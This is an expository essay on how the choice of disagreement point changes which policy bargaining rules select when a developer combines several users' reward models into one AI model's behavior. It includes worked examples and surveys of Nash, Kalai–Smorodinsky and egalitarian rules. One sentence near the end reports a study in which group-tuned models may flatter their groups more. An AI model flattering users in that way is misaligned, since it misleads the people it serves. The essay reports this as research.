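# Choosing the disagreement point when bargaining over AI model behavior

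## One model, many users: reward scores and bargaining rules

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the list of payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree. Rules for choosing a fair agreement usually measure each party's gain from that point, so it affects the outcome even when everyone agrees. Economists developed these rules for wage talks and trade. AI researchers have since applied them to AI models with many users, where the developer has to choose one way for the model to behave even though users want different things from it.

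"Behavior" here means the model's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Developers commonly shape a policy with human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to score responses to match those picks, and further training, called fine-tuning, pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses.

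A single reward model for all users works well enough when they agree, but it mixes their preferences together when they don't. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple example. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and a shared reward model scores the two answers roughly equally, which suits neither user. The developer can instead estimate a separate reward function r_i from each user i's own comparisons, but must still choose a single policy for all users.

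### The missing zero

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

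The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding a function c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the score of every response to x therefore leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons is enough to distinguish the new reward function from the old one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of fine-tuning on preferences without a separate reward model, states this as a lemma and treats the two functions as equivalent. Comparisons are thus evidence that a user likes one response more than another, but not that the user likes either one.

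Developers fill the gap by convention. Some shift the scores so that they average zero, and others subtract the score of a human-written answer. Such conventions can have consequences, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found when they tested one. From each response's score they subtracted the average score of some separately generated responses to the same prompt. The ranking within each prompt survived, as it must. But when they used the shifted scores to pick the best 30 percent of responses from a pool that spanned many prompts, the average helpfulness of the selection fell for all six open reward models in their main test, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The size of the drop varied with which model had written the comparison responses. They also found that training on the average human rating of each prompt's responses improved the selection.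 So a developer can learn something about levels, just not from comparisons. (And one person's 3 out of 4 need not be another's.)

Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't affect ordinary fine-tuning, because the same policy maximizes the score with or without the constant. Adding up several users' rewards is safe for the same reason. But a constant can change the result of rules that multiply rewards or take ratios of them. Suppose one response scores 2 with both users, while another scores 5 with the first user and 1 with the second. The product favors the second response, 5 to 4. If every score in the second user's model drops by 0.5, a change that no comparison could detect, the product favors the first response, 3 to 2.5.

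### The missing unit

Reward scores also lack a fixed unit. People answer comparisons with some noise, which a modeler can represent with a temperature τ, dividing the difference in scores by τ before applying the sigmoid. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every prediction the same. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which fits separate reward weights for each simulated user, removes this ambiguity by forcing the weights to sum to one. That produces a definite number for each person, but the modeler chose the constraint, and it doesn't make one person's point worth the same as another's.

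If one user's scores spread twice as widely as another's, that user may care twice as much, or may have answered more consistently. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) suggests the problem is even worse. It models people as attending to only some of the differences between two responses and falling back on defaults for the rest. Without further restrictions, many different combinations of reward, attention and defaults fit the same comparisons equally well.

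The scale of each user's reward scores matters as soon as a developer adds rewards across users, because doubling one person's scores makes that person count double in the sum. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), on sharing scarce resources, questions whether people's needs can be put on a universal scale and turns to a product of utilities instead. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows in a small game that multiplying one player's utility by a constant changes the measured efficiency of the outcome if efficiency means the sum of utilities, but not if it means the product.

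A rule is scale-invariant if multiplying one user's rewards by a positive number does not change the policy it chooses. This property is appealing for learned rewards because their scale is arbitrary. However, if one user cares ten times as much as everyone else, a scale-invariant rule cannot take that into account. The case for scale invariance rests mostly on not knowing how strongly each user cares, and it would weaken if someone found a trustworthy way to measure that.

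### From rewards to a bargaining problem

V_i(π) is user i's expected reward under a policy π, averaged over prompts and the policy's responses. Each policy gives a list of expected rewards, one per user, and the feasible set is the set of these lists for all available policies. It is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, if the developer can mix policies by using one some of the time and another the rest. A policy is efficient if no other policy would make some user better off without making another worse off.

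The last part of the problem is the disagreement point, or baseline, d, which has an entry d_i for each user. User i's gain from policy π is V_i(π) − d_i. The problem is interesting only if at least one policy gives every user a positive gain.

Subtracting the baseline also solves the problem that reward scores have no natural zero. Suppose user i's reward model adds an unknown offset c_i(x) to its score on each prompt x. The policy determines the responses but not the prompts, so the average offset is the same constant for every policy. It shifts V_i(π) and d_i by equal amounts and drops out of the difference. This works only if the developer computes d_i from the same reward function on the same prompts; if someone sets d_i to zero by hand, the offset remains. The collection of prompts must also be fixed. In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of later prompts,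 so the offsets may not cancel.

### Three rules

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, started from much the same position. In his theory a person's utility function u represents the same preferences as au + b for any positive a, so neither the zero nor the unit means anything by itself. Nash set the zero at "no cooperation" and left the unit free. He then asked what a solution for two bargainers should look like, and made three assumptions about it:

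- Efficiency: the solution is not a point that both bargainers could improve on.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
- Independence: if the set of possible agreements shrinks but the old solution is still available, it remains the solution.

Modern accounts list scale invariance as a fourth axiom. For Nash it was already there in the theory of utility. Together these conditions leave exactly one rule, which extends to any number of users. The Nash rule chooses, among policies that leave no user below the baseline, the one that maximizes

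(V_1(π) − d_1) × (V_2(π) − d_2) × … × (V_n(π) − d_n)

To sketch the proof, we first rescale the two utilities so that the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, its mixtures with (1, 1) would also be feasible, because the set is convex, and some of them would have a larger product. Next, we draw a large square around the whole set, symmetric between the two bargainers, with one side along the line where utilities sum to 2. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would force the answer (1, 1). The real set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence its answer is the same.

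The unit used for each user's rewards doesn't affect how the Nash rule ranks policies. Multiplying user i's rewards by 3 triples that user's gain under every policy, which triples every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves this for a baseline that averages each participant's utility over all the options. The rule instead compares percentage changes in users' gains. At the Nash solution, no switch to another feasible policy can make these changes add up to more than zero. Each percentage depends on the size of the gain, which depends on the baseline. The baseline therefore sets the zero point for gains and also helps set the rate at which the rule trades one user's reward against another's.

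Independence is the axiom that people dispute. It implies that options nobody ends up choosing have no bearing on what is fair, even when one of them was somebody's favorite. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a monotonicity condition: if new options appear and the best that the other party could hope for stays the same, a user should not lose from the change. Let a_i be the most that user i could get from any policy that leaves everyone at or above the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximizes the smallest of the fractions

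(V_i(π) − d_i) / (a_i − d_i)

With two users, this rule gives each user the same fraction of their largest possible gain. With three or more, exact equality can require wasting reward, for instance when a third user is fully satisfied whichever of the other two wins. The rule is scale-invariant because a multiplier on a user's rewards cancels out of the fraction. The baseline enters the rule both directly and through a_i.

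The egalitarian rule drops the denominator and maximizes the smallest of the plain gains, V_i(π) − d_i. It goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1977). The rule is strongly monotonic, meaning that no user loses when the set of options grows. But it is not scale-invariant, so equal gains only make sense if a point of reward means the same for every user. This is the kind of comparison the paper's subtitle refers to.

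*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) compares the rules on a worked example. The European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on EU goods while it joins. The candidate prefers a high tariff and the EU prefers a low one. If talks fail, both get a payoff of zero. The table gives the tariff that each rule selects under three descriptions of the parties' payoffs.

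| Rule | EU gets 1 − t, candidate gets t | EU's payoffs doubled | Candidate gets √t instead of t | Scale-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Egalitarian | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.38 | No |

Doubling the EU's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, but under the egalitarian rule it reduces the EU's payoff, as originally measured, by a third. With learned rewards, a careful annotator could lose out in the same way just by answering consistently. Taking the square root of the candidate's payoffs does change its preferences, because it makes the candidate more averse to risk, and this changes the outcome under all three rules.

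All three rules give the same result if someone adds a constant to both a user's rewards and their baseline, a weaker property that Kıbrıs calls translation invariance. The plain sum of rewards needs no baseline, so a developer who trusted the units to be comparable across users could add up the rewards without choosing a disagreement point. The developer needs a baseline when they want a rule that doesn't depend on comparable units.

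### Simulated and actual bargaining

Nash modeled bargaining between two people, whom he assumed to be highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. In Kıbrıs's formulation, each party can also bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing to agree. In this setting, the disagreement point is a fact about the world that the theorist doesn't choose, even if it is unfair.

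When a developer applies these rules to an AI model, the users usually don't negotiate. The developer estimates their reward functions, computes or approximates the feasible set, and solves for the policy. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies bargaining and welfare objectives as "non-game" methods, which optimize a formula over everyone's utilities, and separates them from work in which the parties act strategically, for example by misreporting what they want. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also computes the outcome from estimated preferences, but uses voting instead of bargaining. It learns a small set of shared reward functions and each annotator's weights on them from comparisons, then passes the resulting individual preferences to a voting-style rule that picks the winner.

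Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can be read as a description of what negotiators will do or as an arbitrator's recommendation. Only the latter reading fits a simulated bargain. In a companion paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. A developer can rely on the axioms, but the negotiation model doesn't obviously apply where nobody negotiates, makes threats or walks out. The developer therefore has to pick the baseline in a simulated bargain and give the justification that a real breakdown of talks would otherwise have supplied.

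The simulation also depends on estimates that a real negotiation would not need. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooling a single comparison from each annotator cannot separate a population that is indifferent from one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences. A bargaining rule that depends on the distribution of gains requires that distinction. In the work they survey, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences, under certain structural assumptions. Nash's utilities come from choices between gambles, which justifies averaging them over uncertain outcomes, whereas Bradley–Terry scores come from the noise in people's choices between definite responses. Treating the expected score as a person's utility from a randomizing policy therefore assumes that the two would match, which the comparisons don't test.

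### Four candidate baselines

There are four main candidates for d:

- The model before fine-tuning: d_i is user i's expected reward under the reference policy, the model as it stood before the fine-tuning that the developer is deciding on.
- A random policy: d_i is user i's expected reward under the uniform policy, which gives every response in a stated list the same probability.
- Each user's worst outcome: d_i is the lowest expected reward that any available policy would give user i.
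- The status quo: d_i is user i's expected reward from what users have now and would keep if nothing were agreed, usually the currently deployed model.

All four disagreement points are expected rewards that the developer can compute from the user's own reward model. On a fixed set of prompts, the unknown zero point of the reward scale therefore cancels whichever one is used, so the developer has to choose among them for other reasons.

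## How the baseline changes the chosen behavior

The four baselines can lead to very different policies. In the example below, two users' preferences stay fixed, but the probability of the response the first user likes ranges from one-third to seven-eighths, depending only on which baseline the developer chooses.

### The baseline as a weight

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As long as every user's gain is positive, the Nash rule therefore picks the policy that maximizes

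log(V_1(π) − d_1) + log(V_2(π) − d_2) + … + log(V_n(π) − d_n)

This form suits machine learning, where training improves an objective in small steps. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses it in an optimizer for training on several objectives at once, and takes the baseline from the training itself. In the first phase, the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium. The losses at that equilibrium become the disagreement levels, and the second phase searches for parameters that improve on all of them.

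Suppose a small training step changes user i's expected reward by ΔV_i. The sum of logarithms then changes by approximately

ΔV_1 / (V_1 − d_1) + ΔV_2 / (V_2 − d_2) + … + ΔV_n / (V_n − d_n)

Training weights each extra point of reward for user i by 1/(V_i − d_i), where V_i − d_i is the user's gain over the baseline. A user half a point above the baseline has a weight of 2, while one five points above it has a weight of 0.2. If the developer raises d_i, user i's gain shrinks and the weight grows, so the next training step favors user i more. Training settles where no available change would increase the weighted total of users' rewards.

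The chosen policy also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum of the users' rewards. By choosing a baseline, the developer indirectly chooses how much weight each user gets, but can't know the weights in advance because they depend on the solution.

A user's weight grows without limit as their gain approaches zero, so the Nash rule never leaves a user exactly at the baseline when some policy would give everyone a positive gain. A mistake in d_i also matters most for users with small gains. Setting the baseline 0.1 too high raises the weight of a user with a gain of 0.5 by 25%, but the weight of a user with a gain of 5 by only 2%.

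Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the baseline d_i affects the chosen behavior through the fraction (V_i − d_i)/(a_i − d_i), which the rule equalizes across users. Raising d_i subtracts the same amount from the numerator and denominator, which lowers user i's fraction, so the chosen behavior has to shift in user i's favor to make the fractions equal again. A higher d_i may also reduce a_j, the most that user j could get while everyone else stays at or above their baselines. That raises user j's fraction and shifts the behavior further in user i's favor.

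### Two users and four baselines

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with response A, B or C. User 1's reward model scores them at 4, 0 and −2, and user 2's scores them at 0, 4 and −4. Moving probability from C to A or B makes both users better off, so efficient policies use only A and B. If p is the probability of A, user 1's expected reward is 4p and user 2's is 4(1 − p), so every efficient policy has a total expected reward of 4.

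The two gains, 4p − d_1 and 4 − 4p − d_2, always add up to the same number, 4 − d_1 − d_2. A product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Setting the gains equal gives the Nash rule's answer:

p = 1/2 + (d_1 − d_2)/8

Each point by which user 1's baseline exceeds user 2's is worth 12.5 percentage points of probability.

Suppose the reference policy gives A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%, while the currently deployed model gives A 80%, B 10% and C 10%. User 1's expected reward under the reference policy is 0.1 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.2. The other baselines are calculated the same way.

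| Baseline | d_1 | d_2 | Probability of A, Nash | Rewards of users 1 and 2, Nash | Probability of A, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.325 | 1.30 and 2.70 | 0.338 |
| Uniform policy | 0.67 | 0 | 0.583 | 2.33 and 1.67 | 0.583 |
| Worst outcome | −2 | −4 | 0.750 | 3.00 and 1.00 | 0.571 |
| Status quo | 3 | 0 | 0.875 | 3.50 and 0.50 | 0.875 |

Bargaining from the reference policy, which leans toward B, produces a policy that also leans toward B. Bargaining from the deployed model, which leans toward A, gives user 1 seven times as much reward as user 2. Both results are calculated correctly, since each bargained policy is efficient and splits the gains over its own baseline equally.

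The worst-outcome row is less intuitive. User 1's baseline is much lower there than under the uniform policy, yet user 1 does better because user 2's baseline has fallen even further. The result depends on how strongly each user dislikes C, a response that none of the chosen policies gives. If user 2 scored C at −2 instead of −4, the worst-outcome baseline would produce an even split. Nash's independence axiom doesn't rule this out, because it applies when options are removed and the disagreement point stays fixed, whereas here C is the disagreement point.

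In the table, the two rules agree when neither user's baseline is negative, because each user's maximum gain is then the whole surplus over the baselines. They differ most when the baseline is the worst outcome. User 1 could then gain up to 6 points and user 2 up to 8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each user five-sevenths of their maximum gain, which is better for user 2 than equal gains would be.

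The Kalai–Smorodinsky figures also depend on how a_i is defined. Kıbrıs mentions a variant in which a_i is the best user i could get from any policy, including those that leave someone else below the baseline. With that variant, the reference policy gives 0.400 instead of 0.338, and the status quo gives 0.800 instead of 0.875.

Engineers who use the rule to balance competing design goals have found the same sensitivity. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, warn that the solution depends strongly on the disagreement point. They describe a standard choice called the nadir, which takes the worst value of each objective among the *efficient* options only. In the example above, the nadir is zero for both users and produces an even split under either rule. So "each user's worst outcome" could mean the worst among all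 options or the worst among the efficient ones, and switching from the first to the second moves the Nash result from 0.75 to 0.5.

### When one user's baseline rises

In the formula for p, raising d_1 while holding everything else fixed always helps user 1. More generally, Thomson (1987) showed in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* that under the best-known bargaining rules, a party's payoff does not fall when its own entry in the disagreement point rises.

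For the Nash rule the argument is short. Call the policy chosen before the increase "old" and the policy chosen after it "new". Before the increase, the old policy had at least as high a sum of logarithms as the new one, and afterwards the order is reversed. The increase in d_1 must therefore have cost the old policy at least as much as it cost the new one. But raising d_1 takes more off log(V_1 − d_1) when user 1's gain is small than when it is large. User 1's gain under the old policy thus can't have been the larger of the two. (If the old policy now leaves user 1 at or below the raised baseline, there is nothing to prove, since the new one doesn't.)

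The result assumes that everyone knows each party's fallback. According to *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022), if each party knows only its own fallback, the outcome may not depend at all on how good those fallbacks are.

*On the Sensitivity Matrix of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2005) shows that under the Nash rule, raising one party's disagreement payoff always makes at least one other party worse off. With only two users, raising user 1's disagreement payoff therefore hurts user 2, but with more users, some may be unaffected.

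In an example with three users and two responses, A and B, users 1 and 3 score A at 4 and B at 0, user 2 scores A at 0 and B at 4, and every baseline is zero. The Nash rule chooses A two-thirds of the time. If user 1's baseline rises to 2, the probability of A rises to about 79%. User 3's expected reward then rises from 2.67 to 3.15, although user 3's own baseline hasn't changed, and user 2's falls from 1.33 to 0.85.

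Thomson also considered a stricter requirement, that only the party whose fallback improved should gain. In *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, Bossert (1994) reports that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules fail this requirement when there are three or more parties, while the egalitarian rule satisfies it. Bossert also shows that under the egalitarian rule all the other parties lose the same amount.

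That result is of limited use for an AI model because it assumes that one party's utility can be thrown away without affecting anyone else's. In the three-user example, the egalitarian solution after the increase would be payoffs of 3, 1 and 1, which requires discarding two points of user 3's reward. But a model that gives A three-quarters of the time necessarily gives user 3 three points. Users who share a taste with someone whose fallback improves will tend to benefit under all three rules.

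Shared tastes can also produce what Bossert calls a transfer paradox, in which raising one party's baseline and lowering another's hurts the party whose baseline rose. In the three-user example, this happens when all baselines start at zero, then user 1's rises to 0.4 and user 3's falls to −4. User 3 now looks very well off compared with the new baseline and gets a small weight. User 3's weight had also raised the probability of A, so that probability falls from 67% to 61%, and user 1 ends up worse off.

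Thomson's guarantee covers a change to one entry of the disagreement point while the others stay fixed. A developer who switches from, say, the uniform policy to the reference policy changes every entry at once, so a user can't tell from their own entry alone whether the switch will help them.

### Products with no stated baseline

A developer who maximizes the product of the users' rewards without subtracting anything is still using the Nash rule, with a baseline of zero for everyone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the disagreement point as a fallback that a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit".

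Suppose that one option is worth 1 to the first user and 9 to the second, while another is worth 3 and 5. The products are 9 and 15, so the Nash rule with a zero baseline picks the more equal option. Adding a constant c to every reward changes no comparison that either user would make, but the products become

(1 + c)(9 + c) = c² + 10c + 9

(3 + c)(5 + c) = c² + 8c + 15

Adding a constant c to the rewards while still measuring from zero has the same effect as lowering the baseline to −c. When c is greater than 3, bargaining selects the unequal option.

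In the expansion, c² is the same for both options, the coefficient of c is the sum of the two rewards, and the constant term is their original product. As c grows, the choice therefore depends more on the sum of the rewards. When everyone is far above the baseline, the gains are proportionally almost equal and so are the weights, which makes a Nash rule with a very low shared baseline close to a plain sum.

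Under the Nash rule, lowering the shared baseline can hurt minorities. Suppose 60 users prefer formal answers and 40 prefer casual ones, and each gets a reward of 1 for the preferred style and 0 for the other. With a baseline of zero, the Nash rule gives formal answers 60% of the time. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, finds the same proportional result for people who share a radio and each like one station. If the shared baseline is −c, the share of formal answers becomes 0.6 + 0.2c. At a baseline of −1 it is 80%, and at −2 the 40 users never get a casual answer. With a very low shared baseline, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead comes close to equalizing how far each user falls short of their best outcome, which here means formal answers half the time.

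Moulin also describes a case in which the obvious zero doesn't work. A town lies along a line from 0 to 1 and must place a facility that everyone wants nearby. The natural zero for each resident is a facility at their own location, but every other location then gives them negative utility, so the product of utilities is useless. One can instead set the zero at a distance of 1 for everyone, or at the farthest the facility could be from each resident. Moulin says this choice greatly affects the result.

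An example with two residents, one at 0 and the other at 0.5, shows why. Counting from a distance of 1 puts the facility halfway between them, at 0.25. Counting from each resident's own farthest distance puts it at 0.5, where the second resident lives. Because the second resident lives in the middle of town and can never be more than 0.5 from the facility, the second method gives that resident a better baseline and therefore more influence over the location.

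The same issue comes up in work on human feedback. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) estimate a reward function for each of several parties, then maximize the product of the parties' average rewards. The 2024 version measured rewards from each party's worst outcome. In the 2026 revision, each reward is instead the sum of a learned part, which lies between −BL and BL for fixed B and L, and a constant C_0 larger than BL. The constant keeps every reward positive and cancels out of every comparison. The paper states that different values of C_0 may lead to different best policies and that all its guarantees assume a fixed value.

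The size of C_0 relative to BL determines how strongly the rule can favor the worst-off party. The parties' average rewards lie between C_0 − BL and C_0 + BL. With no baseline subtracted, a party's weight is one divided by its average reward, so the worst-off party can count at most (C_0 + BL)/(C_0 − BL) times as much as the best-off. C_0 must exceed BL, but that allows very different limits. If C_0 is 1.1 times BL, the limit is 21. If C_0 is 10 times BL, it is about 1.2, and the rule barely differs from adding up the rewards.

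Zhong and colleagues motivate their approach with two parties and three responses. One party scores A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other scores them in reverse, so B is the compromise. Adding a constant can't dislodge B in this case, because all three responses have the same total. But if B were worth 0.45 to each party, a constant above about 2 would make the product favor A or C, either of which gives one party its favorite and the other its least favorite. (This is for a model that must settle on a single response, in line with the paper's restriction to non-random policies in this part of the analysis.)

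A constant chosen to keep a formula well-defined may happen to be a sensible baseline, but there is no reason to expect that. Zero on a reward model's scale doesn't correspond to any outcome a user would get without an agreement. Stating the constant at least lets readers check how much the chosen behavior depends on it.

### Bargaining prompt by prompt or over averages

Both V_i(π) and the objective in Zhong and colleagues' paper average a user's reward over all prompts. A developer could instead solve a separate bargaining problem for each prompt x, with its own baselines d_i(x). The two approaches can produce quite different policies.

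Suppose two users disagree about two equally common prompts, each with two possible responses, A and B. User 1 cares more about the first prompt, and user 2 cares more about the second. On the first prompt, user 1 scores A at 4 and B at 0, while user 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. On the second, user 1 scores A at 1 and B at 0, while user 2 scores A at 0 and B at 4. The baseline is the uniform policy, which is worth 1.25 to each user on average.

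When the users bargain over each prompt separately, the model stays at a 50–50 split between A and B, because any move away from it helps one user and hurts the other. Bargaining over average rewards across the two prompts lets them trade. The model then gives A on the first prompt and B on the second, which raises each user's average reward from 1.25 to 2.

The trade leaves user 2 below the baseline on the first prompt, with 0 instead of 0.5. That seems fine if both users send both kinds of prompt. It's harder to defend if the average covers prompts that user 2 never sends, because user 2 then loses on the first prompt and is never compensated. Averaging makes the bargain depend on the mix of prompts, so someone has to decide what that mix is.

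Averaging across prompts also requires each user's reward scores to be on the same scale for every prompt. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a benefit on one prompt makes up for a concession on another. Scores from a Bradley–Terry model meet this requirement only if the user's choices are equally noisy on every prompt. Separate Nash bargains don't need a common scale, because rescaling a user's rewards on one prompt doesn't change the Nash solution for that prompt.

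Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, study a related choice for systems that take a sequence of actions. They compare a policy that gives two users rewards of (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half with a policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. They measure welfare by the geometric mean of the rewards, which ranks outcomes the same way as the product. The random policy scores slightly higher when welfare is calculated from average rewards, but it scores zero when welfare is calculated for each run, because one of the users gets nothing in each run. Fan and colleagues prefer to judge each run, so that a policy that is unfair in every run can't count as fair.

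This is stricter than bargaining prompt by prompt, where a coin flip between A and B still counts as a compromise. The results in the table above all rely on such coin flips. If a developer used the worst-outcome baseline and computed the product of gains for each response actually given, A would score 6 × 4 = 24 and B would score 2 × 8 = 16, so the model would always choose A.

Judging each run also makes the computation harder. Earlier work had shown how to optimize the welfare of average rewards efficiently, but Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the best expected Nash welfare is intractable in general, as is approximating it beyond a certain accuracy. Their proof uses long episodes in which early choices affect what is fair later. Single answers to unrelated prompts avoid this difficulty because each prompt is a separate, small problem, but long conversations and multi-step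 tasks may not.

Maximizing a plain sum of rewards leads to the same behavior whether the developer adds up rewards within each prompt or over the whole collection. In the two-prompt example, it picks A on the first prompt and B on the second either way. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, connects this property to utilitarianism by showing that any efficient rule that also satisfies a linearity condition must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximizes a sum. Myerson interprets the linearity condition as a condition on whether welfare is judged before or after uncertainty is resolved.

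### Rules that need no baseline

The sum of utilities is also the main example of a rule that works without a disagreement point. Moulin notes that, among rules that rank outcomes by a formula over everyone's utilities, only the sum is unaffected by where each person sets zero, and only the Nash product is unaffected by each person's choice of unit. A developer who wants a ranking that depends on neither choice has to use the Nash product and measure each person's utility from a baseline.

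Maximizing the sum of the users' scores requires a common scale, and in the running example a tiny change in scale changes the result. As the scores stand, every mixture of A and B totals 4, so they all tie. If user 2's scores are multiplied by 1.01, always choosing B gives the highest total, and if user 1's are multiplied by 1.01 instead, always choosing A does. The policy therefore depends on a 1% difference in units that no one could verify.

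Rescaling each user's rewards before adding them up does not remove the baseline's influence if the developer uses the baseline as the lower end of the scale. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) rescales rewards, holding that it is meaningless to compare absolute utility levels across people but meaningful to compare how well off people are relative to their best possible outcomes. That comparison needs a lower end as well as an upper one, since 3 is three-quarters of the way to 4 only if the scale starts at 0.

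In the running example, each user's best outcome is worth 4. Measured from the worst outcomes, the distance to the best is 6 for user 1 and 8 for user 2. Dividing by these distances gives user 1's points more weight, and the sum picks A every time. Measured from the reference policy, the distances are 4.2 and 2.8, so user 2's points get more weight and the sum picks B every time. The baseline affects this rule even more than it affects the Nash rule, because the sum does not favor compromises.

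Maximizing the sum can also leave a user worse off than under the baseline. Kıbrıs points out that allowing only policies that everyone prefers to disagreement solves this. The baseline then serves only as a floor that determines which policies are allowed. In the running example, using the status quo as the floor allows any probability of A from 75% upward. Using the reference policy allows any probability up to 70%, so no efficient policy satisfies both floors.

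Other rules measure how far each user falls short of their best outcome. Kıbrıs describes a family of these rules, due to Yu, that choose the policy whose rewards are closest to everyone's best rewards. If the developer takes those best rewards over all policies, the rules don't use a baseline, and they give an even split in the running example. But they aren't scale-invariant, so, as with the sum, changing the units of one user's rewards can change the chosen policy.

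When people's comparisons don't fit any scoring function, Zhong and colleagues combine the parties' pairwise preferences directly, without reward scores. They look for a von Neumann winner, a randomized choice of response that wins at least half the time, on average, against any alternative. This rule needs neither a zero nor a unit. In the running example, though, A and B tie with each other and both beat C, so every mixture of A and B is a von Neumann winner.

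## The case for measuring from the model before fine-tuning

The reference policy is the easiest of the four baselines to obtain, because fine-tuning starts from a saved model. That model has usually been trained on a large body of text (pretraining) and then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) gives the SFT checkpoint as its example of a reference policy. *BA-DPO* (2026), which adds bias terms for individual annotators to a standard fine-tuning method, uses the SFT policy as the zero point of every comparison in its experiments.

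### A promise the developer can check

To measure gains from the reference policy, the developer runs both models on the same prompts, scores the responses with user i's reward model, and subtracts:

V_i(π) − V_i(π_ref) = average over prompts x of [π's average score on x − π_ref's average score on x]

Suppose the new model averages 7 on one prompt and 2 on another, while the reference policy averages 5 and 1. The user's gain, averaged over the two prompts, is 1.5. Adding 100 points to every score on the first prompt would leave that gain unchanged. The other baselines share this property, but the reference policy is a model that already exists, so the developer doesn't have to draw up a list of possible responses or search for the worst one.

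More importantly, measuring from the model before fine-tuning lets the developer promise that training will leave no user worse off on average. The developer can always keep this promise, since leaving the model unchanged gives every user a gain of zero. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks a policy that leaves a user below the baseline, so the developer can use either and still keep the promise.

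*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) proves a version of this guarantee for prediction models that serve several groups. It measures how much each group's prediction error falls from a baseline predictor, as a fraction of the largest fall that group could get. It then maximizes the smallest fraction, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Choosing the baseline predictor would give every group a fraction of zero, so the best achievable minimum can't be negative. The proof needs the baseline to be one of the available options, as the reference policy is.

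The guarantee is not automatic. In one of their tests, a model predicts workers' incomes in North Dakota from age, which is about ten times more informative for non-white workers than for white workers. A common method minimizes the largest shortfall from any group's own optimum. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and left white workers worse off than the baseline, by 74% of the improvement they could have had. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave both groups 57%. (The baseline here predicts the average income for everyone, so it knows much less than a pretrained language model does.)

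Users can also check the promise themselves by comparing old and new responses, but they need to report how much they gain or lose, not just which response they prefer. Suppose the new model's reward is 2 points higher on 60% of prompts and 4 points lower on the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user would pick the new response about 54% of the time, even though their average reward has fallen by 0.4.

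A guarantee about rewards covers only what the reward models capture. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tunes a separate model for each demographic group on that group's survey answers, then compares each tuned model with the base model on how well it fits the group's views and on seven measures of sycophancy. A group could get a model that fits its views better but also flatters it more.

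### Why staying close to the reference is not enough

Developers already tie fine-tuning to the reference policy, but with a different tool. The usual training objective is expected reward minus a penalty, γ × KL(π‖π_ref), where γ sets the penalty's strength and

KL(π‖π_ref) = sum over responses y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two policies match and grows as they move apart. It limits how much a user can lose but doesn't rule out losses. If a user's scores span R points, that user loses at most R × √(KL/2) points by moving to a policy with divergence KL.

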